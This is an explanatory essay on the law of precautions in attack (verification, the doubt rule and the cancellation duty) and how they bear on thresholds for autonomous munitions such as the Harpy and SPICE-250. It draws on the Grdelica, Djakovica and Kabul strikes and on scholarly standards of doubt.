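# When an autonomous system should abort under doubt: the law of precautions in attack and the reject option in machine learning

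## The two errors, the law and the weapons in question

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, limits how the parties to a war may fight. Much of it concerns whom and what they may attack. Attackers often cannot be certain what they are looking at, so the law requires them to check their targets, treat doubtful cases as civilian, and call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful.

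Weapons that find their own targets raise the same problem. Such a weapon compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target, and the comparison is rarely certain. Someone has to decide how close the match must be before the weapon strikes. Selective prediction, a branch of machine learning, deals with a similar question. It allows a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) to give no answer when it is likely to be wrong.

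### The rules on attacks

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The United States is not a party. A survey by Pocar from about 2001 also listed Israel among the states that had not ratified the treaty. This matters here because Israeli companies make both of the weapons described below. Customary law, the rules that states follow in practice and accept as law, still binds states outside the treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization, conducted a large study of these rules, partly to cover conflicts in which a treaty rule does not apply to the state concerned.

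A military objective is a target that an attacker may lawfully strike. For objects, Article 52 of the Protocol sets two conditions. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralization must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. A tank meets the first condition by its nature, whereas a hotel meets it only through its use, for as long as troops are staying there. Here, the term also covers people, mainly enemy soldiers.

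Under the Protocol, a civilian is anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to certain related groups, such as organized militias. The Protocol protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. A civilian object is any object that is not a military objective. In case of doubt, Article 50(1) requires attackers to assume that a person is a civilian. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. These two presumptions form the doubt rule, and governments disagree about how much doubt triggers them.

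Article 57 adds a list of precautions. The first is the verification duty, which requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective. "Feasible" means practicable in all the circumstances at the time, humanitarian and military. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, counts among the military considerations the risk to the troops who would have to gather more information and the competing demands on scarce reconnaissance equipment. The duty is therefore one of effort. States negotiating the Protocol rejected a draft requiring attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military, because they thought an absolute duty unrealistic. A commander who checks properly and still hits a civilian lorry has not necessarily broken the rule. But if the mistake becomes apparent before impact, the separate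 cancellation duty in Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend the attack.

The verification duty applies to the particular object that the attacker is about to strike, so approving a category of targets is not enough. This is especially important for machines. Sari gives the example of a mobile rocket launcher. Rocket launchers as a class are plainly military objectives, but knowing this does not help anyone tell whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

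### What an autonomous weapon does

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense and the ICRC use similar definitions, although diplomats negotiating in Geneva have argued about the wording for more than a decade.

The word "selects" can suggest more freedom than these machines have. People choose the category of target beforehand and describe it in what ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* calls a target profile. This might be the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, or its speed and direction. After activation, the weapon searches its assigned area, compares what it detects with the profile, and applies force to an object that matches. The people who launched it do not know which object it will strike, or exactly when and where.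 Sari thinks it unrealistic for now to expect a weapon in the field to take over the whole process of choosing targets, because it would need computing power and access to intelligence closer to what a headquarters has.

An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Sari excludes them, arguing that a mine only reacts to whatever sets it off and does not select among possible targets. Software that recommends targets to a human falls outside both definitions because it does not apply force itself.

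Autonomous weapons have been in service for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy introduced in 1980, detects and shoots at incoming missiles without operator input during the engagement. According to the ICRC, militaries today typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and almost always with supervision by an operator who can intervene. In those conditions, the identity of the target is seldom in much doubt. But the ICRC also says that militaries are expanding the types of target and the situations in which they use these weapons, and this makes errors about civilian status more likely.

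### The Harpy and the SPICE-250

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile that can circle over an area before it attacks. IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls it a fully autonomous weapon that "searches, identifies, acquires, attacks and destroys enemy radar targets". Its seeker picks up radar emissions, and IAI advertises on its product page that operators can launch it without knowing where the target is. According to Sari, the Harpy flies to a predefined area and orbits there, compares any radar signal it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, and dives onto a match. If the radar stops emitting before impact, the weapon aborts automatically.

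The SPICE-250, a winged bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael Advanced Defense Systems, relies on a camera. It has a 75-kilogram warhead and a range of 100 kilometres, and it can navigate without GPS by matching camera images to stored images of the terrain. In June 2019 Rafael announced that it had tested automatic target recognition on the bomb; *Rafael unveils new Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Learning technologies in SPICE-250* (Valpolini, 2019) reproduced the announcement. Before the strike, the system learns the characteristics of a target type through deep learning, a form of machine learning that extracts patterns from many examples. During the flight, the pilot selects the target type and allocates a target to each bomb. Near the target area, the recognition software starts working, and the bomb homes in either autonomously or with a human in the loop.

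Gideon Weiss, a marketing executive at Rafael, gave further details in C4ISRNET's *Israel's Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs* (2019). The software separates vehicles of interest from those it has learned to ignore, and its recognition becomes more robust as the training data better represent the real target. An operator can abort the attack or redirect the bomb over a two-way data link until a few seconds before impact. When the interviewer asked whether the bomb would pick a secondary target if it could not find the first, Weiss said this was up to the users, who also decide "how to define target recognition probabilities".

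In its standard use, the SPICE-250 is a borderline case under the definition of an autonomous weapon, because the pilot has already assigned a target. Sari therefore considers an extended version, in which a similar munition searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery whose positions are unknown at launch. The munition must classify each vehicle it finds and choose among those that qualify as targets.

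Determining a target's status is harder for a munition of that sort than for the Harpy. The Harpy recognizes its target by the hostile radar emission that puts it in the target category, and a tractor emits no such signal. A camera records only shapes and textures, and the software has learned which of these usually go with a launcher or an artillery piece. Sari calls them proxy features because they stand in for the legally relevant facts. The identification is only as good as the connection between the features and those facts, which a tarpaulin or poor light could plausibly weaken. In Sari's account, the image-based munition must also track a chosen vehicle until impact and keep the identification current, whereas the Harpy strikes upon confirmation.

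There are also doubts that no camera can resolve. The ICRC gives the example of an autonomous weapon meant to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians could easily trigger it. The trucks may look identical from above, but their legal status depends on who is using them and for what. Rocket launchers are an easier case because they are military objectives by nature, so once someone has correctly identified a working enemy launcher, there is usually little doubt about its status. The ICRC wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature.

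### False engagements and false aborts

Suppose a commander sends a munition that works like the extended SPICE-250 to search a rural road for mobile rocket launchers, the only category of target the commander has approved. Lorries and tractors also use the road, and for simplicity all of them are civilian. No bystanders are close enough to be harmed, so the separate legal limit on excessive incidental damage does not affect the example. For each vehicle it detects, the software estimates *p*, the probability that the vehicle is a launcher. The munition strikes if *p* reaches a threshold that people set beforehand, and otherwise abstains.

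The system can make two errors. A false engagement is a strike on a protected person or object, in this case a lorry or a tractor. A false abort is a failure to strike a lawful and worthwhile military objective, in this case a launcher. The Harpy's automatic abort can also produce false aborts, since a radar that stops emitting is still a military objective. The attacker may not mind much, because the radar cannot guide missiles while it is off.

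Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. The table uses invented figures for a campaign in which the munition meets 200 vehicles, 64 of them launchers. It assumes that the estimates are accurate, so that, for example, 80% of the vehicles with a *p* of 0.80 are launchers. The last two columns give the errors that would result if the munition struck every vehicle at or above the value of *p* in that row.

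| *p* | Launchers with this *p* | Lorries and tractors with this *p* | False engagements with the threshold here | False aborts with the threshold here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 95 | 136 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 12 | 28 | 41 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 12 | 8 | 13 | 17 |
| 0.80 | 16 | 4 | 5 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 1 | 1 | 45 |

Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.80 spares eight civilian vehicles and lets twelve more launchers escape. Raising it again to 0.95 spares another four civilian vehicles and lets another sixteen launchers escape. To spare the last civilian vehicle, the munition would have to stop firing altogether and let the remaining nineteen launchers escape. The number of launchers that escape for each civilian vehicle spared thus rises from 1.5 to 4 and then to 19. These ratios are the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), for the group of vehicles that each step removes from attack. Whoever sets the threshold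 at 0.80 has accepted, knowingly or not, that the least certain strikes will destroy one civilian vehicle for every four launchers.

Reducing both errors together requires better information. A second pass at a lower altitude, a different sensor, or training images more like the vehicles on this road might provide it. Each would move launchers towards a *p* of 1 and tractors towards 0, leaving fewer vehicles in between. The verification duty requires attackers to improve their information only as far as is feasible. Some vehicles will still have a *p* of 0.60 or 0.80 after that, and the threshold determines what happens to them.

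Additional Protocol I gives no figure for the required level of certainty. Judging by Weiss's answer, Rafael leaves that choice to its customers. In Sari's account, the operator sets the level before launch, when no particular vehicle is in view. At what value of *p* should the munition abort, who should decide that value, and who bears the consequences when the decision is wrong?

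## The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the objective is not military, that it has special protection, or that the incidental harm to civilians and their property is likely to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Hospitals, for example, have special protection even when they belong to an army.

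In the example of the munition searching a rural road, there are no hospitals or bystanders, so only the first condition can arise. On a real road, the risk of excessive harm would be a serious difficulty. Sari points out that nobody can compare the harm with the advantage until there is a specific target, so if a munition chooses its target after launch, the comparison has to wait until then. Sari describes three ways of handling this. The munition can send its sensor data to a human, which slows the attack. It can make the comparison itself, although nearly everyone agrees that current systems lack the judgment to do so. Or its users can program it to disengage whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which is technically easier but makes the weapon much less useful. This last option is also stricter than the law, which forbids only excessive harm.

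Cancelling an attack ends it, while suspending it allows it to resume later. The choice depends on the reason for stopping. If the supposed rocket launcher turns out to be a lorry, the attack should be cancelled. If a bus has pulled up next to a real launcher, the attack can be suspended until the bus leaves. Whether suspension is practical also depends on the weapon. A loitering munition can circle while it waits, but a bomb already gliding towards its target cannot wait long.

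### Where the wording came from

The ICRC's 1973 *Draft additional protocols*, which governments used as the basis for negotiating the treaty, contained an earlier version of the rule: "those who launch an attack shall, if possible, cancel or suspend it". The accompanying commentary explained that this stage needed a separate rule because the observations that planners relied on might have been partly wrong, or circumstances might have changed profoundly since then.

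Compared with the draft, the final text adds special protection as a reason to stop and leaves out "if possible". It also no longer mentions those who launch the attack, stating only that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" without specifying who must do it.

The verification duty, by contrast, binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack". During the negotiations, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry out such duties. According to Sari, most states now reject that limit. The British military manual places responsibility on anyone with some discretion in how they carry out the attack, from commanders-in-chief to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who must cancel or suspend an attack, so it is most naturally read as binding anyone with the power to stop it. For a munition with a data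 link, this could include the operator watching the video as well as the commander who ordered the launch.

The rule also exists in customary law, which matters for states outside the treaty. Henckaerts, in *Study on customary international humanitarian law*, lists it as Rule 19. It obliges each side to do "everything feasible" to call off or pause an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Rule 19 applies to wars between states and to conflicts with armed groups, including civil wars. The word "feasible" restores something like the "if possible" of the 1973 draft. The treaty and customary versions are probably close in practice, because it would be pointless to require a gunner to call back a shell.

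### Verifying, presuming and cancelling

People often run the cancellation duty together with the verification duty and the doubt rule. The three have different triggers and require different things.

| | Verification duty | Doubt rule | Cancellation duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | Article 57(2)(a)(i) | Articles 50(1) and 52(3) | Article 57(2)(b) |
| When it applies | Before any attack | When there is doubt about a person's status, or about the military use of a normally civilian object | When it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive |
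| What the attacker must do | Everything feasible to check the target | Treat the person or object as civilian | End or pause the attack |

An attacker can comply with one of these rules and still break another. A crew might make every feasible check, remain unsure whether a farmhouse is an enemy command post, and bomb it anyway. That crew has met the verification duty but may have broken the doubt rule. Another crew might have no doubt when it releases a guided bomb, then see children in the doorway. If it can still steer the bomb away and does not, it may break the cancellation duty.

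The doubt rule applies when it is doubtful whether a target is a military objective, whereas the duty to cancel applies when it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Suppose that the munition on the rural road gives a vehicle a *p* of 0.95 and begins its dive. From the new angle, the supposed launch tubes look more like pipes on a flatbed, and the estimate falls to 0.60. The vehicle is still more likely to be a launcher than a lorry, so it has not become apparent that it is a lorry. But if the commander set the threshold at 0.80, the munition would not have started an attack on an estimate of 0.60. Does the law require the munition to break off the attack?

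### The argument for stopping

The argument that it does has five steps:

1. The verification duty concerns the particular object that the attacker is about to strike.
2. The duty continues until the strike.
3. New information can undo an earlier verification. If the evidence no longer supports the conclusion that the target is military, the attacker must check again.
4. If no feasible check removes the doubt, the doubt rule requires the attacker to treat the target as civilian.
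5. Attacking a civilian or a civilian object is unlawful, so the attacker must stop.

On this view, Article 57(2)(b) deals with the clearest cases, and the other rules deal with the rest.

National military manuals give some support to the second step. Sari cites the British manual, which tells commanders to review target lists constantly as new information arrives. The Danish and Norwegian manuals state that putting someone on an approved list does not complete verification, and the Norwegian manual requires attackers to identify a person again after losing sight of them. For the third step, Sari relies partly on the US manual, where the first feasible precaution is to check whether the information about a target is accurate and reliable.

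Someone who rejects one of these steps could still appeal to Article 57(1), which requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes a group of legal experts who concluded that the word "constant" means the people planning and executing an operation may never ignore its effects on civilians. The experts were discussing cyber operations, but they were interpreting the same phrase. An operator who sees that the target may well be a farmer's lorry and could easily divert the munition, but lets it continue, is hardly taking constant care.

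### The narrower reading

The first objection to requiring cancellation on mere doubt is the wording. Articles 50 and 52 use the phrase "in case of doubt", while Article 57(2)(b) uses "becomes apparent". If the drafters had wanted mere doubt to stop an attack in progress, they could have repeated the earlier phrase. The commentary on the 1973 draft also assigned verification to planning and deciding, and cancellation to launching. Even Sari, who regards verification as a continuing duty, has it end at "the actual commencement of the engagement", which may come before impact. If it does, the second step of the argument for cancelling under doubt fails for the last part of the flight.

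The third step also has a weakness. The verification duty requires only the checks that are feasible, and a munition in its final dive may have no feasible way to check again.

At the fourth step, not every doubt triggers the doubt rule. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that attackers may sometimes strike despite some doubt, since states have always done so and governments differ on how much doubt they allow. Article 52(3) covers only doubt about whether a normally civilian object is being used for military purposes. On the rural road, the doubt is about whether the object is a lorry or a launcher. Schmitt and Schauss think it self-evident that doubt can also rule out attacks on other objects, but this goes beyond the article's wording.

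The argument for stopping is convincing for the period before the munition commits to a vehicle, because the engagement has not yet begun and the verification duty still applies, even if we accept Sari's view of when it ends. During the dive, the narrower reading fits the text of Article 57 better, so the argument for stopping has to rest on the doubt rule and the duty of constant care.

If doubt requires a halt, the munition must break off whenever *p* falls below the 0.80 threshold before impact. On the narrower reading, a much lower threshold applies once the dive begins, and the munition must break off only when it is apparent that the vehicle is civilian, perhaps at a *p* of 0.05. It could then continue towards a vehicle whose *p* had dropped to 0.30, which is more likely to be a lorry or tractor than a launcher. That result is hard to reconcile with rules intended to spare civilians,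 at least when breaking off is easy.

How much of the flight falls into this disputed period depends on when an attack begins. The ICRC holds that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates it. The whole search is then part of the attack, and on the narrower reading, doubt alone might not trigger the duty to cancel at any point during the search. The ICRC does not accept this consequence, and says the user must ensure at activation that anything the weapon strikes will be a military objective at the time of the strike, allowing for foreseeable changes. Sari objects that nobody can complete the verification at activation, because there is no individual target yet. If Sari is right, verification continues during the search, and the disputed period shrinks to the time between commitment and impact.

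### Weapons already in flight

Many weapons cannot be recalled once fired. Jensen accepts this for missiles and field guns, and concludes that the person choosing the target must keep applying the law until launch. The duty to cancel therefore lasts only as long as someone can still cancel or suspend the attack. It ends at firing for an artillery shell and a few seconds before impact for a SPICE-250 with a working data link.

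This creates an awkward incentive, because a military could shorten the duty by buying weapons that it cannot call back. The drafting history suggests that the law has no general requirement for a means of recall. Before the 1973 draft, some government experts proposed that weapons capable of serious damage to civilians should carry a safety device to make them harmless if they escaped control. The commentary in the *Draft additional protocols* recorded the proposal, but the ICRC did not put it into the draft article, and Article 57 does not contain it either.

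In some situations, Article 57(2)(a)(ii) may still indirectly require attackers to use a weapon they can redirect. It requires them to take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons, so as to avoid or minimize incidental harm to civilians. If a commander has two suitable munitions and can redirect only one, this rule favours that one wherever civilians might wander into the blast area.

Jensen goes further for autonomous weapons, which "must have the capacity to cancel or suspend an attack". The weapon must be able to respond to evidence from outside and to evidence it gathers itself, and states should test for this when they review the legality of a new weapon. This demand can apply to autonomous weapons and not to missiles because a gunner chooses a missile's target before firing, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses its target after launch. If nobody else can decline a doubtful target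 at that point, the weapon has to be able to do so. This reasoning requires the weapon to be able to hold back until it commits to a target, but not obviously to be able to swerve away in the last second.

The Harpy aborts automatically when it loses the radar signal, but that loss gives no reason to think that the target is civilian. If an ambulance parks beside a radar that keeps emitting, the signal stays the same, so the ambulance's arrival does not trigger the automatic abort. This abort is therefore not evidence that the Harpy can carry out the cancellation duty.

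### The second bomb at Grdelica

On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. Both of its guided bombs struck a passenger train that was crossing the bridge, and at least ten people died. A committee reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations war crimes court, and concluded that the bridge was a legitimate military objective. The relevant condition for cancelling or suspending the attack under Article 57(2)(b) was therefore excessive harm to the people on the train.

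The first bomb shows that the duty to cancel an attack ends once the attack can no longer be stopped. The committee found from the cockpit video that the train became visible only while the bomb was in flight. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said that the airman guiding the bomb noticed movement less than a second before impact, too late to divert it.

The second bomb is harder to defend. Clark said that the pilot, still believing that the mission was to destroy the bridge, aimed at the opposite end from where the train had come. By the time the bomb got close, smoke and cloud covered the bridge, and parts of the train had slid forward into the new point of impact. Amnesty International's *NATO/Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) argued that this attack appeared to breach Article 57, because the pilot knew that the train was on the bridge,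 whether or not smoke hid its exact position. The only defence would have been that destroying the bridge at that moment was important enough to justify the likely deaths, and NATO had not claimed this.

The crew knew about the train but could not see through the smoke how many people the second bomb would hit. Poor visibility is a reason to wait if doubt counts as well as apparent harm, but it helps the attacker if only apparent harm counts. The bridge, unlike a rocket launcher, could not be moved, so the crew would probably have lost little by suspending the attack.

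The committee was divided over whether the crew had been reckless in dropping the second bomb, but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. Its advice was about criminal charges, and an attacker can fail to take a required precaution without committing a war crime. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Says NATO Didn’t Commit War Crimes*, prosecutor Carla del Ponte told the Security Council in June 2000 that NATO had made some mistakes but had not deliberately targeted civilians. Amnesty's main complaint about the second bomb was that the crew should have stopped the attack, which is a separate question from whether they deliberately targeted civilians.

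### Suspicion at Djakovica

Two days after Grdelica, NATO aircraft bombed vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo, believing they belonged to Serb forces. Many of the occupants were refugees, and about 70 to 75 people died. According to the ICTY committee's reconstruction, doubt arose during the attack. At about 12:40, someone pointed out that Serb forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size. Observers at the scene thought the convoy contained both military and civilian vehicles. At about 13:00, an order suspended attacks until the crews could verify the target.

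The committee noted in NATO's favour that the attack stopped as soon as anyone suspected that civilians were present. Suspicion is a lower standard than something becoming apparent, so the remark fits the view that doubt should be enough to halt an attack. But the committee was again advising on criminal charges and did not say that the law required a halt at that point. The remark is also hard to reconcile with the committee's own timeline, in which about 20 minutes passed between the first recorded doubt and the order to stop, and one aircraft appears to have dropped three bombs between 12:35 and 12:45.

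### What the video showed in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization, but the military believed he was preparing another attack for the Islamic State group. The missile killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, reviewed the strike for the Pentagon and reported in November 2021 that it had not violated the law of war. He attributed the mistake to confirmation bias, communication breakdowns and errors in execution. The drone's video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch. The people conducting the strike did not notice the child, which Said considered easy to do in real time.

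The duty to cancel offered Ahmadi little protection. The people involved in the strike were confident that the car was a legitimate target and interpreted what they saw accordingly, so their mistake never became apparent to them. A duty that begins only when a mistake is discovered cannot help when nobody suspects one, so protection in such cases depends mostly on the earlier duty to verify the target.

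The child also raises the question of whom something must be apparent to. The evidence was on the screen, but nobody who could stop the strike noticed it. If the test is what those people actually noticed, an inattentive crew would be responsible for less than a careful one. A better test is what a reasonably attentive crew would have noticed in the time available. That test is hard to apply to an autonomous weapon that sends back no video. A munition trained only to tell launchers from lorries could record a child beside its target without alerting anyone.

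## How much doubt bars an attack

Additional Protocol I does not specify how much doubt bars an attack, though hardly anyone reads the doubt rule as barring every attack made with some doubt. Governments, courts and scholars have given different answers, and the choice between them affects which vehicles the munition on the rural road may strike.

### What the doubt rule covers

Under Article 50(1), a person whose civilian status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) is narrower, covering only objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes". If there is doubt whether such an object is being used to make an effective contribution to military action, it "shall be presumed ...".

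Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, described gaps in this rule in the Articles of War series *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). In their reading, Article 52(3) protects only objects that ordinarily serve civilians alone, which excludes means of transport and communications facilities. They also read it as covering only doubts about an object's present use. It does not cover doubts about the object's location or its purpose, meaning the use the enemy will make of it later, although either can make the object a military objective.

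Article 52(3) may do little to protect the farmers on the rural road, because a lorry is a means of transport. Article 50(1) may protect them more. A lorry normally has a driver, so doubt about whether the vehicle is a launcher is also doubt about whether the driver is a soldier, and Article 50(1) does not exclude people in vehicles.

The two provisions use different verbs, and neither verb specifies how much doubt bars an attack. The conference that negotiated the Protocol replaced "presumed" with "considered" in the rule on people, to avoid confusion with a separate presumption about prisoners of war. Nasu and Watts think the change matters, because lawyers associate a presumption with burdens and standards of proof, which soldiers in combat cannot apply. Schmitt and Schauss cite a commentary by three participants in the conference, Bothe, Partsch and Solf, for the opposite view that "considered"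 means "presumed".

The delegates also rejected proposals to weaken the rule. One, from Belgium and the United Kingdom, would have removed the presumption once there were reasonable grounds to suppose that a person was about to commit a hostile act. Another would have exempted objects close to the front line. Its supporters argued that soldiers would not respect a rule that put them at such risk. The rule therefore covers troops at the front, but they have no guidance on how unsure they must be before it applies.

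### What governments require

The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol says that even if the doubt is only slight, those who plan an attack must ask for more information and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance. This advice concerns the verification duty, so slight doubt obliges planners to look again but does not by itself forbid the attack. The commentary is stricter about people whose status seems doubtful. Arthur van Coller, in the same Articles of War series, quotes its advice to consider them civilians, and therefore not to attack them, until further information is available. That advice does not specify how doubtful their status has to be.

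A vehicle with a *p* of 0.95 leaves slight doubt. If the munition has enough fuel for a second pass, it should make one. If the estimate is still 0.95 afterwards, the advice about slight doubt does not rule out a strike.

The United Kingdom requires more doubt before the presumption applies. Its military manual follows a statement it made when it ratified the Protocol in January 1998. Under that statement, commanders have to decide using the information available to them at the time, and they have to treat a person as a civilian only if "substantial doubt" remains after they have assessed it. The rule does not override their duty to protect their troops or preserve the military situation. France made a similar statement about troops and the military situation when it joined in April 2001. Australia's 1991 ratification statement, which appears in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional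 to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, includes the same point about available information but does not mention substantial doubt.

Schmitt and Schauss infer from the British wording that military circumstances help determine whether a doubt is substantial. States and scholars disagree about how much risk soldiers should accept to spare people who may be civilians. Even without that complication, the British standard is hard to turn into a numerical threshold. A 5% chance that a vehicle is a lorry is hardly a substantial doubt, and a 40% chance surely is, but reasonable people could disagree about 20%.

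According to Nasu and Watts, under Norway's manual attackers weigh the doubt against the consequences of not attacking and the importance of the attack. Van Coller found that most other manuals repeat the Protocol with small changes. Under Spain's manual, soldiers must presume that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian. Israel, which is not a party to the treaty, has a similar rule for objects. Nigeria lets soldiers resolve doubt about an object by stopping and searching it. Troops at a checkpoint on the rural road could do this, but a munition could not.

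US troops adopted a standard called positive identification for ground combat in Afghanistan and Iraq, and allied forces also use the term widely. The cards summarizing the US troops' rules of engagement (orders on when soldiers may use force) defined it as "reasonable certainty" that the proposed target was a legitimate military one. Schmitt and Schauss warn against treating the standard as evidence of what the law requires, because governments often make their rules of engagement stricter than the law for policy reasons. In 2013 the US adopted a stricter standard, also as a policy choice, for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. It required "near certainty" both about the target and that no non-combatants would be hurt.

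### The American reversal

Until 2023, the US Department of Defense denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. Its Law of War Manual, first published in 2015, warned that such a presumption might require more certainty than the realities of war allow, and might encourage defenders to mix military objectives with civilians. The department reversed this position in a July 2023 revision of the manual. Articles written before then, including Schmitt and Schauss's, describe the earlier position.

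*The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note published by the American Society of International Law, quotes the new text. Commanders must now presume that persons and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. They must decide in good faith, which means having an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is military. There is no fixed standard of evidence or proof. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from a wrong decision, the risk to friendly forces, and the expected military advantage.

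Commanders who meet these conditions and take feasible precautions may attack "even if they have some doubt", but they may not rely on mere speculation. For example, they may not target a man if all they know about him is that he is of military age.

The new presumption is broader than the Protocol's because it covers all objects, including lorries, and applies whether or not there is doubt. Nasu and Watts complain that it requires soldiers to regard everything around them as civilian until they have disproved it, which is more than the Protocol requires even of the states that have joined it. But the presumption is also weak, because any information that "indicates" a military objective might overcome it. Brian Cox, writing in the same Articles of War series, objected that military lawyers would have to advise commanders to presume that a target was civilian without being able to tell them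 how certain they must be to overcome the presumption.

### The reasonable attacker

Courts and expert groups have mostly avoided naming a degree of doubt. In 2003, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, an ICTY trial chamber held that nobody may attack a person if it is not reasonable, in the circumstances, to believe that the person is a combatant. Under a manual on air and missile warfare produced by a group of experts convened by Harvard, doubt bars an attack if it would cause a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances to hold back. Schmitt approves of both standards in a post for the same Articles of War series.

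*Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka* (Schmitt, 2024) reports on a workshop at the US Naval War College for legal scholars and military lawyers from the United States, Israel, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The group generally accepted that the law does not require absolute certainty or set a fixed threshold, although individual members did not necessarily agree with every conclusion.

A reasonableness test suits a tribunal reviewing what a person did, because the judges know what the person saw and how much time there was. It is less useful to someone who has to set a threshold before launch. For that purpose, the definition in the air and missile manual is nearly circular, because under it the commander should choose the level of doubt that a reasonable commander would choose.

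The sources give some idea of which circumstances matter. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting lists the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation, and the harm a wrong decision would probably cause to the attacking forces or protected people. The US and Norwegian manuals add the military importance of the attack. If these factors are relevant, the permitted doubt should vary with the stakes. Scholars have proposed three ways to work out how.

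### Corn's tiers

Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor, proposed in 2012 to borrow from the law of the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. American courts require police to have more information for more intrusive actions. Police need only reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly in the street, but they need probable cause to make an arrest. Under Corn's proposal, the information required for an attack would depend on the consequences of attacking the wrong target. Schmitt and Schauss summarize the resulting scheme, which has four tiers.

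| Target | Information needed |
|---|---|
| Enemy soldiers and military equipment, especially in a war against a conventional army | Reasonable suspicion |
| Objects that normally serve civilian purposes | Probable cause |
| Civilians taking a direct part in the fighting | Preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) |
| Unconventional targets outside an area of active hostilities | Something like clear and convincing evidence |

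The bottom tier sets a low standard because a conventional army follows known patterns. When radar traces incoming shells back to a position, gunners may fire at it without seeing it. Corn thinks this is acceptable in a conventional battle, but would require more evidence when the enemy wears civilian clothes and fights from among civilians.

The scheme is simple enough to teach, but it is hard to apply when the doubt is about which tier a target belongs to. If a vehicle on the rural road is a launcher, it is military equipment, and reasonable suspicion is enough to attack it. If it is a lorry, it belongs to a higher tier. The munition needs a standard because the vehicle's identity is uncertain. Corn could reply that the setting should determine the tier. Reasonable suspicion might be enough on a track that leads only to an enemy artillery position, but a road between two farms would call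 for more.

Even so, the lower tiers permit a lot of doubt. Corn places reasonable suspicion and probable cause below preponderance, so an attacker can meet either one when a target is more likely to be civilian than military. American courts have declined to express either standard as a percentage, so it is unclear how far below 0.50 Corn's tiers might let *p* fall.

### Haque's floor

Adil Haque, another American law professor, set out a theory in a 2012 article and revised it in a 2017 book. Haque starts with a minimum for every attack, which is that the attacker must reasonably believe the target is lawful. As Schmitt and Schauss describe it, the evidence that the person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected, and must also be weighty or reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all rather than suspending judgment.

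The second part matters because all the evidence can point one way even when there is very little of it. Suppose a single blurred image contains something like a launch tube and nothing that suggests a lorry. A careful observer would wait for another image before deciding what the first one shows.

Above the minimum, Haque requires more certainty when less is at stake militarily. Suppose a soldier sees three armed men. If they pose no immediate threat to anyone, the soldier should attack only if "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents. If the soldier suspects that they are about to attack a similar number of soldiers or civilians, it is enough to be reasonably confident of this. If they seem about to attack a much larger number, a reasonable belief is enough. By the same logic, a reasonable belief might justify attacking a suspected insurgent leader when waiting for better evidence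 is not feasible, but attacking a suspected member who does only minor office work might require near-certainty.

On Haque's view, the required certainty rises quickly as the value of the target falls, because killing is morally worse than letting die. An attacker who mistakenly kills an innocent person has killed someone, while an attacker who mistakenly spares a dangerous person who then kills an innocent one has only let someone die. Suppose that each mistake would lead to exactly one innocent death. If killing and letting die were equally bad, it would be permissible to attack whenever *p* was above 0.50, but if killing is worse, *p* must be higher.

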